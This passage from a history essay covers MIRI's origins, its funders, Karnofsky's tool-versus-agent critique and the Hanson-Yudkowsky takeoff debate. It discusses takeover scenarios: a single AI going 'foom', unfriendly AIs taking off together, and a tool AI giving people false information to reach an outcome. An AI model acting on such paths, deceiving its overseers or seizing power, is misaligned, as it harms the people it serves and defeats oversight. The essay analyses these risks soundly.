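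Both had a point. To keep the AI from killing everyone, someone had to work out a safe design, and whoever arrived first had to use it. In 2001, Yudkowsky had already planned for the possibility that another project would arrive first. He hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who would help other AI projects with their goal systems and could sign their confidentiality agreements.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

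Designing a stable goal system also requires choosing its goals. In 1999 Yudkowsky had said that he should make the decisions about the AI's programming himself, but in 2001 he wanted the AI's final values to be independent of any programmer's opinions.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should base its values on the mental design all humans share and on abilities that vary along a bell curve, but not on individual beliefs. He argued that if the AI combined the preferences of everyone on Earth, selfish ones would mostly cancel out, since each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would add up. He compared the selfish preferences to ordinary light and the altruistic ones to a laser. But prejudices can also add up, as when most people dislike the same minority.

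*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised this part of the theory. Yudkowsky wrote that the text was current as of May and should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", but the insight took two days.

LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the main idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond that Fred wants. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, so someone who knows where the diamond is and wants to help him should give him box B.

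The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then take its goals from the wishes these improved people agree on. This is a better answer to the problem of shared prejudice, at least if prejudices tend to disappear when people know more. It also gives people less reason to fight over who builds the AI, since the builders' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

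Fred's case is easy because he lacks only one fact and his goal stays the same. Growing up further together would change what people want, possibly in many different ways. Somebody has to choose how far the AI should take the process and what counts as an improvement, and those choices may largely determine the result. The improved people might also agree on very little.

Having to succeed on the first attempt makes all this harder. The procedure is partly meant to overrule what people say they want, so their protests would not prove that it had gone wrong. Fred can open box B and see whether the diamond is there, but humanity might not find out whether the procedure had worked until after the AI had acted.

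## How the movement reached donors, AI companies and effective altruism

In February 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. In a notice quoted in the AI Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*, it said the move should help it keep in touch with donors and find staff and collaborators. Over the next fifteen years it found plenty of donors, staff and collaborators, though many of the people it reached never shared its expectation of a sudden takeoff.

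### Thiel's money

The best known of the new donors was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he matched donations up to a total of $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and joined the Institute's board of advisers that February. Tyler Emerson, then the Institute's executive director, wrote in a message printed in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that the Institute's vision, and especially Yudkowsky's work, had impressed Thiel. Emerson had reason to promote the Institute, but he was also correcting a post that credited him with winning Thiel over.

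Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Thiel. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* describes a 2010 event where he invited about 200 guests to hear from eight unusual charities, including the Institute, and offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per charity. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a second-hand source, puts his foundation's gifts to the Institute at more than $1,627,000 in total. That is a small sum for a billionaire, but about three times the Institute's whole 2009 budget of $541,080.

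Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, became a major donor soon afterwards. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, he and Edwin Evans, an existing supporter, matched gifts up to $125,000. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on threats to humanity.

### The Singularity Summits

In 1999 Yudkowsky was vetting applicants for a mailing list. Seven years later, on 13 May 2006, the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University. It was formally a Stanford event, and its sponsors included the Institute, Kurzweil's website and a student transhumanist group. An attendee quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list.

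Several speakers came from the old circle, including Bostrom, Drexler, Max More and Yudkowsky. But the organisers also invited Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's self-driving car team, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who objected to the whole enterprise in a talk called "Being good enough".

The later programmes, listed in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, were just as mixed. In 2006 Kurzweil spoke on whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a talk called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", Goertzel gave one called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", and Yudkowsky presented his three schools. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* adds a 2010 debate between the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the biologist Dennis Bray on whether people would soon be able to emulate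 biological systems. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks innovation has slowed, debated the point with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

Someone who attended the Summit every year would have heard a lot about the singularity without being taught any one view of it. They would also have heard the magician James Randi on scientific consensus and a biologist on a mouse that regenerates. *The Singularity Wars*, a history written by a supporter in 2013, calls the Summit the Institute's main form of publicity but says it was "always off-topic". Famous speakers made the Institute look serious by attending, whether or not they agreed with it.

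### Recruiting through rationality

The Institute found its most committed recruits by writing about human reasoning rather than AI. In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog on errors in human judgement. Yudkowsky became a main contributor, and the two men argued about takeoff there in 2008. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong as a community site, and that April he finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well.

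According to a commenter on *The Singularity Wars*, essays about future technology had not attracted enough people who could think about the future in "non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky first gathered people who cared about careful thinking, and the Institute then returned to AI. The author had doubted that this detour was necessary, because they had simply come across the Institute's website in 2005, but conceded in the comments that the rationality writing had worked much better.

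The *Timeline* reports that many participants in the Institute's visiting fellows programme had first heard of it through LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote a Harry Potter novel in which Harry is a rationalist. Surveys found that the novel was an early point of contact for at least four of the Institute's major donors in 2013. In 2012 the Institute turned its training in reasoning into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

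LessWrong also overlapped with what became effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In late 2010, before the movement had its name, the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, read Overcoming Bias. He wrote the most thorough criticism the Institute had yet received, but later directed far more money to it than Thiel had given.

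### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the San Francisco summit in August 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis talked about combining neuroscience with machine learning to build general AI. Legg talked about measuring intelligence and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. They met Thiel around the time of the summit, and he became an early investor. The programme confirms their attendance, but the account of the meeting with Thiel comes from later recollections. By 2012 Yudkowsky was describing Hassabis as a serious builder of general AI with several million dollars in venture capital.

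The summit helped DeepMind's founders reach an investor who took general AI seriously when few others did. It didn't convert Legg, who already knew the movement well, as his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky about Friendliness shows.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company. If he was right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped to create a leading developer of the technology he was warning about. Altman was a co-founder and should know, but he gave no details, and he may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted to stop such companies.

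The movement also has links to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. In 2011, Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, joined a phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Institute. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that he met the Institute's staff in 2013 to discuss their strategy. Christopher Olah, another co-founder, appeared at the 2012 summit as one of Thiel's young fellows. These contacts show that the future founders knew of the Institute's arguments early, but not that they accepted them.

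### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007. GiveWell (2010) published his view that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still did not think the Institute was a good place to give money, and in May 2012 he explained why on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

He had three main objections to the Institute's argument:

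1. **A "Friendly" AI would still be extremely dangerous.** Suppose the Institute designs one, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the proof that it is safe. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone then switched it on. Cryptographers regularly find mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice, and this proof would have to be right the first time.
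2. **The Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.** It took for granted that an advanced AI would pursue goals of its own.
3. **The scenario depends on a "discrete jump".** Specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another. Karnofsky expected such tools to change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written beforehand would be useless, and compared the effort to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

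The third objection is close to one Hanson made in 1998. Karnofsky also wrote that nobody seemed to have argued publicly for the jump. That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who had been arguing for it for fourteen years, though mostly in mailing-list posts, web essays and blog debates.

The second objection attracted the most attention. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. He described the two kinds of program as follows:

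| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data | The same |
| Second step | Explain the action and its likely results to the user | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky argued that such a program would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about. It might help researchers work out how to make a safe agent.

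He expected supporters to object that a self-improving AI must be an agent, and replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and then stop, producing a better tool. He also thought that the relevant ability to self-improve would come with strong general AI or after it. If so, there could be no seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, since a program would already be very useful as a tool before it could take off.

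### His doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky was equally critical of the Institute itself. It had produced a great deal of writing but few impressive achievements or endorsements. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, without much evidence. The staff spent much of their time on LessWrong and rationality training, although they were supposed to be developing a theory of Friendly AI. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

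Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation. He rejected that argument and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than giving it.

### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in late 2011, read a draft and took it well. He said the complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered clearly in writing. He said the Institute was already making comprehensive changes.

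Yudkowsky answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He wrote that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a program that plans in the real world could never list and score every action. His example was the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about thirty years of mathematics, programming and computing to find a method that solves any position in at most twenty moves. He argued that a machine that produced better plans than people would be much less like Google Maps, because it would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code.

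He also thought explaining the plan was harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. A useful program therefore needs a standard for choosing what to tell people. If the standard is that people end up with accurate beliefs, the program might select predictions that come true because people believe them. If the standard is a good outcome, it might give people false information that leads to that outcome.

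Finally, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that most software only gives advice. Cars adjust their own stability control, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, because asking a person would take too long.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool would not automatically be safe, but it leaves open whether a tool would be safer than an agent. He admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions. The point about speed and cost has held up best. AI companies now build agents on purpose, since customers often want a program to do the work rather than describe it. Karnofsky had foreseen that people might build agents to gain power, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness.

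### Giving up the word "singularity"

The Institute's name had caused trouble for years. In 2006 a Fight Aging! reader named Kip Werking asked why people who feared the Singularity were trying to hasten it. When Emerson denied that they were, Werking quoted the Institute's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson suggested that he read "singularity" on the site as "Friendly AI", and admitted that some of the text was four or five years out of date.

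A second organisation, Singularity University, then took up the word. The school was headed by Kurzweil and opened with support from Google and NASA, as Gelles (2009) reported in the Financial Times. It taught people about promising new technologies, the sort of thing Yudkowsky called "technoyay", and had little to do with self-improving AI.

In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it was buying the Summit, and according to *The Singularity Wars* it also bought the whole "Singularity" brand. On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Singularity Wars* praised the new name partly because it also avoided "artificial intelligence", a term that had embarrassed the software industry since the early 1990s, though that advantage did not last.

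MIRI also changed its mission statement. In every version from 2000 to 2012, it had called for a "self-improving" or "self-modifying" AI. In the 2013 version, it aimed to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and mentioned building such an intelligence only "as necessary". MIRI gave up most of its public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research. It still expected an intelligence explosion, and Muehlhauser published the book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* two days after the name change.

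### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in early 2013. Its project for riskier giving later became Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2016 Karnofsky was calling AI risk an outstanding cause. He explained why in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

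In 2012 he had reasoned that if so few experts shared the Institute's worries, they must have good arguments against them, and he guessed that these arguments involved the distinction between tools and agents. In San Francisco he met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking foolish, and had no particular counterargument. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, AI researchers' criticisms did not persuade him, and he saw none that used his distinction. A conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that no established field had the relevant expertise.

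This is a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is real. For that, Karnofsky still needed the arguments themselves, and he partly changed his mind about them. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for results, suggested to him that agents might be easier to build than tools. Modern neural networks were also much harder to understand than the transparent programs he had imagined. He acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part, but thought it was a minor one.

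### Open Philanthropy's grants

Despite this change, Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was slow to trust MIRI's research. In 2016 it asked for reviews of MIRI's recent work from eight outside academics and four advisers: Amodei, Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. One of its staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, which dealt with the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within twenty years.

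Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but gave $500,000. It made the grant partly because MIRI had described in depth the problem of aligning an AI's values with human ones as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested, and had inspired or helped other researchers. It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

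A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* announced a further $2,652,500 over two years.

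The largest grant came in April 2020, when MIRI (2020) announced $7,703,750 over two years. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, this covered roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget. Open Philanthropy says in an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) that it paid for everything from Moskovitz and Tuna's funds. MIRI had said that $1.46 million of the grant came through a partnership with Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but according to the update, Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges and never received any money from him.

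The four grants total about $14.6 million, roughly nine times the figure reported for Thiel's foundation. Open Philanthropy, which had come to AI risk partly through people around the Institute, also gave OpenAI $30 million, about twice what it gave the Institute. Karnofsky discusses the OpenAI grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*.

### What the new supporters believed about takeoff

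The Institute's wealthy backers may have given money for reasons other than expecting a hard takeoff. Karnofsky noted in 2012 that Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits badly with the view that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had read the board minutes said that Kurzweil spent most of his time on the Institute's board without knowing he was on it, because of a misunderstanding.

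Karnofsky himself is the clearest case. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the alignment problem, about effective altruists and about how soon transformative AI might arrive. He did not say that he now expected the discrete jump he had doubted in 2012. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent at all. If the world had enough computers to run tens or hundreds of billions of machines as clever as people, the machines would do most of the world's thinking. This danger doesn't require any program to rewrite itself overnight. (Karnofsky is not a neutral observer of the industry, since his wife is Anthropic's president.)

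Of the four advisers, Christiano was the most optimistic about MIRI's research and had thought about these problems the longest. He later became the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff.

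## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In June 2008, ten years after their exchange on the Extropian list, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument about takeoff on Overcoming Bias. The main debate started on 12 November. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was reading at the time, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of people followed it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with contributions from two guests, Carl Shulman and James Miller, and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

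### One project against the rest of the world

According to Hanson, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over the route. Hanson expected "emulations", copies of scanned human brains running on computers, to come first, in about two to six decades. Yudkowsky thought programmers would probably write an AI directly before then.

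Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson also expected very fast change, with a world economy that might double every month, but he doubted that the takeoff would be local, with one project overtaking everyone else put together. In an economy-wide takeoff, the rest of the world speeds up too. Yudkowsky asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could go foom relative to human society.

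For a local takeoff, a project that starts with a millionth of the world's capability needs about twenty doublings to catch up. That takes under five months if it doubles every week, but twenty years if it doubles every year, and it would have to keep its methods from everyone else for most of those years. So a local takeoff requires both very fast growth and a lead that other people can't copy.

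### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from economic history, where he saw long periods of steady growth separated by rare and fairly sudden transitions to a much faster rate. The periods he listed began with the growth of animal brains about 600 million years ago and continued with humans, farming and industry.

| Growth mode | Began about | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | Roughly 100,000 years |
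| Farming | 10,000 years ago | Nearly 1,000 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | About 15 years at present |
| The next mode | Overdue within a century | A week to a month |

The figure for hunting follows from Hanson's remark that farming raised the growth rate by two orders of magnitude, or about a hundred times. The figure for farming comes from an Economist article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, and the one for industry from a later post by Hanson. On these numbers, industry made growth about sixty times faster again. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to two or three months. In 2008, Hanson estimated a week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most.

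Hanson knew that three or four transitions are not many to extrapolate from, and he put the chance that the next one would break the pattern at between a quarter and a half.

The growth modes also don't show who gains, so Hanson looked at how far the winners of past transitions had pulled ahead. The first living things seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. Early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. Hanson attributed this to information leaking more easily, since people could copy their neighbours' farms and factories while chimpanzees couldn't copy human brains. He expected a leader's advantage to shrink when competitors share technical standards or buy parts from one another, and to grow when success depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones.

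### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in private and to reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he counted at most three bursts of such improvement in history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

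The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. He understood in some detail what those tools would look like, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Then he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at making tools.

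Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to build a useful tool. It also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He asked why, if nobody would bet on UberTool, anyone should expect a small team of AIs to do the same thing and take over the world.

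### A race to build emulations

Hanson worked out his alternative most fully for emulations. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and most of them to fail within a decade. The first to succeed would probably be no more than a year ahead of its closest competitor, and it would start selling emulated workers as soon as they were cheap enough, because the revenue would be irresistible. Key insights would bring some large savings, but most of the progress would come from many small savings. The whole economy would then speed up.

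Shulman thought this left out an advantage that no human organisation has had. A government could scan a few capable and loyal people, test the copies exhaustively, and run millions of them at high speed. Because the copies would share the same aims, they could work together far better than any ordinary cartel. Hanson replied that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants".

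Shulman's objection deserved a better answer. It applies to any mind that people can copy, whether or not that mind can recursively improve itself. Hanson's evidence about leaks comes from companies and countries full of people who change jobs, gossip and disagree. Identical copies might do so too, but history has no examples of them.

### Yudkowsky's sources of sudden change

Yudkowsky focused on search, the process of finding rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones, rather than measuring progress by the size of an economy. Natural selection and brains both search in this sense. He argued that in the past the searchers themselves had hardly changed. The cats that natural selection produced did not make it better at searching, and the people who invented science still have much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own way of searching would be different,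 because what it found could improve the searcher. Yudkowsky expected that its ability would then either stay flat, if the AI was too weak to improve itself usefully, or rise very rapidly, which he called going "foom".

He listed five reasons to expect sudden jumps:

- Cascades, in which one improvement opens the way to a different one. Farming led to trade and debt records, and those led to writing.
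- Cycles, in which the same kind of step repeats, as in a nuclear chain reaction.
- Insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did.
- Recursion, in which a mind improves the abilities it uses to make improvements.
- Magic, meaning methods that nobody less intelligent would think of. Victorians imagined giant engines and flying machines, but not nanotechnology.

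Magic is a good reason to be unsure about the limits of a superintelligence, but it doesn't help in estimating how quickly anyone would reach them.

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence was the gap between humans and chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated only a few million years ago. In a dialogue he wrote for the debate, a sceptic watching early humans argues that chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas because they share 95% of their genes with humans. In fact, chimpanzees take no part in the human economy. Natural selection had not sped up since the split, so Yudkowsky inferred that steady improvement in brains can lead to a sudden jump in what brains achieve.

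Hanson thought the species boundary explained this. Chimpanzees had no way to acquire the genes for a better brain, whereas people constantly acquire one another's inventions. Yudkowsky answered that people couldn't install an AI's improvements in their own heads either. But another AI might be able to use them, and Hanson asked why they wouldn't spread between AIs. An improvement to an AI is software, which is easy to copy once somebody has it but also fairly easy to keep on a private computer. We can't tell from the chimpanzee example which of these matters more.

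### The nuclear pile in numbers

For cycles, Yudkowsky used the reactor that Fermi's team built in Chicago. If each neutron leads to *k* new ones, those lead to *k*² more, then *k*³, and so on. As long as *k* is below 1, the total is finite:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

| *k* | Total neutrons for each one at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | About 1,670 |
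| 1.0006 | No limit |

Fermi's team watched this happen as they pulled a control rod out of the pile in stages. Each time, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off, until the last twelve-inch pull, when it kept climbing. Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium, but anyone who had studied only the graph would have expected the count to level off again. With the pile's *k* of 1.0006, ten steps add less than 1% to the number of neutrons, while in a nuclear bomb, where *k* might be about 2.3, they turn one neutron into more than 4,000.

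Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to explain why some kinds of self-improvement fail. Suppose a compiler makes itself 20% faster and uses the time it saves to look for more improvements. On his simplified assumptions, its *k* is 0.2, so the gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had been in a similar position. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but it can't improve the parts of the brain that do most of the work of writing. If Engelbart's tools could help with only a tenth as much of the work as he expected, a hoped-for gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Engelbart also got most of his technology from outside his laboratory. If a laboratory creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making it 50% more productive speeds up that progress by just 0.5%.

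This is a good answer to the UberTool example, because it explains why a company can improve its tools for years without pulling far ahead of everyone else. But it also supports Hanson, because it implies that a local takeoff depends on how much of the relevant progress happens inside one project. A project that needs other people's chips and research can have a low *k* even if AI research as a whole has a high one.

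Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was underrating ordinary tools. Yudkowsky had suggested that computers gave people perhaps a 10% advantage, and Hanson asked if he really believed that an office worker in 2008 had so small an advantage over one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only the part of the gain that goes into further improvements counts, but neither had a figure for that part.

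### Self-sufficiency

Yudkowsky expected future projects to depend less on the outside world. A molecular factory could make its own parts and solar cells, and emulated researchers could do the research. He pointed out that small leads would then matter much more. If the researchers ran at 10,000 times human speed, a fifty-minute lead would give them nearly a year of extra work. He thought a race between such projects could remain stable, but less easily than competition in the computer industry.

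Hanson had criticised this kind of thinking in his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He argued that futurists tend to imagine small groups that produce everything they need, like the tribes of our ancestors. Many expect self-sufficient colonies in space, although one in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build it. Technology makes isolated groups more capable, he wrote, but it also helps groups that trade, so they stay far ahead. When Yudkowsky said that nanotechnology would encourage automation, Hanson agreed but replied that automated factories could still specialise and send each other parts.

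Hanson's rule has long held for people, who specialise largely because nobody has time to learn every occupation. An AI that could learn them all, or copy itself and train each copy in a different one, would have less reason to trade with others for skills. It would still need raw materials, energy and machines, which is why so much of Yudkowsky's case depended on molecular factories.

### Talking past each other

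Hanson and Yudkowsky spent a surprising amount of the debate on how to conduct it. Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the search process matter most, natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest jumps in growth, followed by cells, sex, writing and science. He found little sign of this. Perhaps two of five dramatic events in the early fossil record fitted. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing didn't help with farming.

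Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him to derive such predictions. He also thought Hanson was counting the wrong thing. A new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better, and if the supply of prey is fixed, there will be fewer wolves even though their design has improved. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he hoped there was other data to connect them to.

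Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's categories. He thought that calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all singularities very nearly assumed the conclusion. He argued that all the recent growth rates came from human brains running at the same speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, he expected technology to advance faster too, though he wouldn't say by how much. Hanson replied that people always have to understand new things with ideas they learned from old ones, and that thousands of economists had tested his ideas over decades. Yudkowsky had also claimed that economists don't study where discoveries come from, but he withdrew this when Hanson and a reader pointed him to the literature on the subject.

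Both criticisms are fair. Hanson's series is too short to show what AI must have in common with farming, and Yudkowsky's theory could fit almost any growth rate. Faster minds would probably do more research, but one project wouldn't necessarily keep the benefits.

Hanson asked several times for Yudkowsky's main argument and eventually wrote a version of it himself. Yudkowsky preferred to settle the premises one at a time. After Yudkowsky posted his scenario about nanotechnology, Hanson said Yudkowsky finally seemed to be laying out the heart of his argument. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know what the heart of it was from Hanson's perspective.

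Hanson and Yudkowsky also worried about different things. Hanson listed the conditions that let one competitor dominate the rest and called them "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected that friendliness is about an AI's goals, and that a dominant AI with good goals would be friendly. He added that many unfriendly AIs might trade with one another, take off together and leave humans with nothing. If so, someone would still have to solve the problem of AI goals even in an economy-wide takeoff. Hanson expected human owners to be safe for the same reason rich people usually are today, because others seldom gain by destroying them.

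### The dispute as a question about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky moved closer to Hanson's method. He recast the dispute as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment and sorted the possible answers by their value of *k*.

In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because returns are logarithmic. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back log(1,000), or about 6.9 units. Reinvesting those raises its total return to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", roughly Hanson's view, *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each cycle is short.

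He proposed that each side write down its curve for these returns and say which curves history has already ruled out. He presented this as an open problem. Fermi could predict what his pile would do because he understood uranium, and nobody understood minds nearly as well. An AI may also look for a way around whatever is holding it back, whereas a nuclear pile doesn't try to push out its control rods.

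The paper made the argument about speed much clearer. It clarified the argument about locality less, because *k* can describe one AI or all the world's AIs together. If returns are high for the whole population of AIs but low for each one separately, the result is the kind of fast takeoff Hanson expected.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became superhuman after three days. It was also simpler than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two.

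Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he remembered it, Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies matter more than a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better for it. In about two years, and without rewriting themselves, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that reality had proved more extreme than he was, and admitted that he hadn't predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

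Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more powerful general tool, like sorting algorithms. He said software engineers already had many such tools and still had to combine them in complicated ways to get anything done, and he did not expect the next simple tool to be the last one anybody needed. In *How Different AGI Software*, a post about an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky over Go programs, he had granted that a small team can sometimes make one large advance in secret, but said that big advances are rare and most value comes from many small ones.

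AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that AI can pass human level quickly and with little human knowledge, at least in a game with fixed rules that a computer can play millions of times. It is much weaker evidence that one project can keep such an advantage, since Facebook released a strong Go program based on the same approach the following year.

### Language models

Large language models, which learn by predicting text, tested the two views on a much wider range of tasks. Yudkowsky later said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He counted this in his favour against Hanson. But he also concluded, less in keeping with his old position, that AI might reach or pass human level in interesting ways without recursive self-improvement, and that the world might then spend some time with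 such systems before any foom began.

Hanson (2023) wasn't persuaded that the danger had increased. *AI Risk Again* listed what a local foom would require. One small project would have to find a single, extraordinarily powerful innovation and stop everyone else from using it. The resulting system would have to be better than people at nearly everything, including managing its own enormous organisation. It would also need goals of its own, and its owners' tests would have to miss that those goals were bad. Hanson accepted that all this was possible but thought it very far from past experience. He now expected the next economic transition to take about a decade, which seemed to him long enough to notice such problems.

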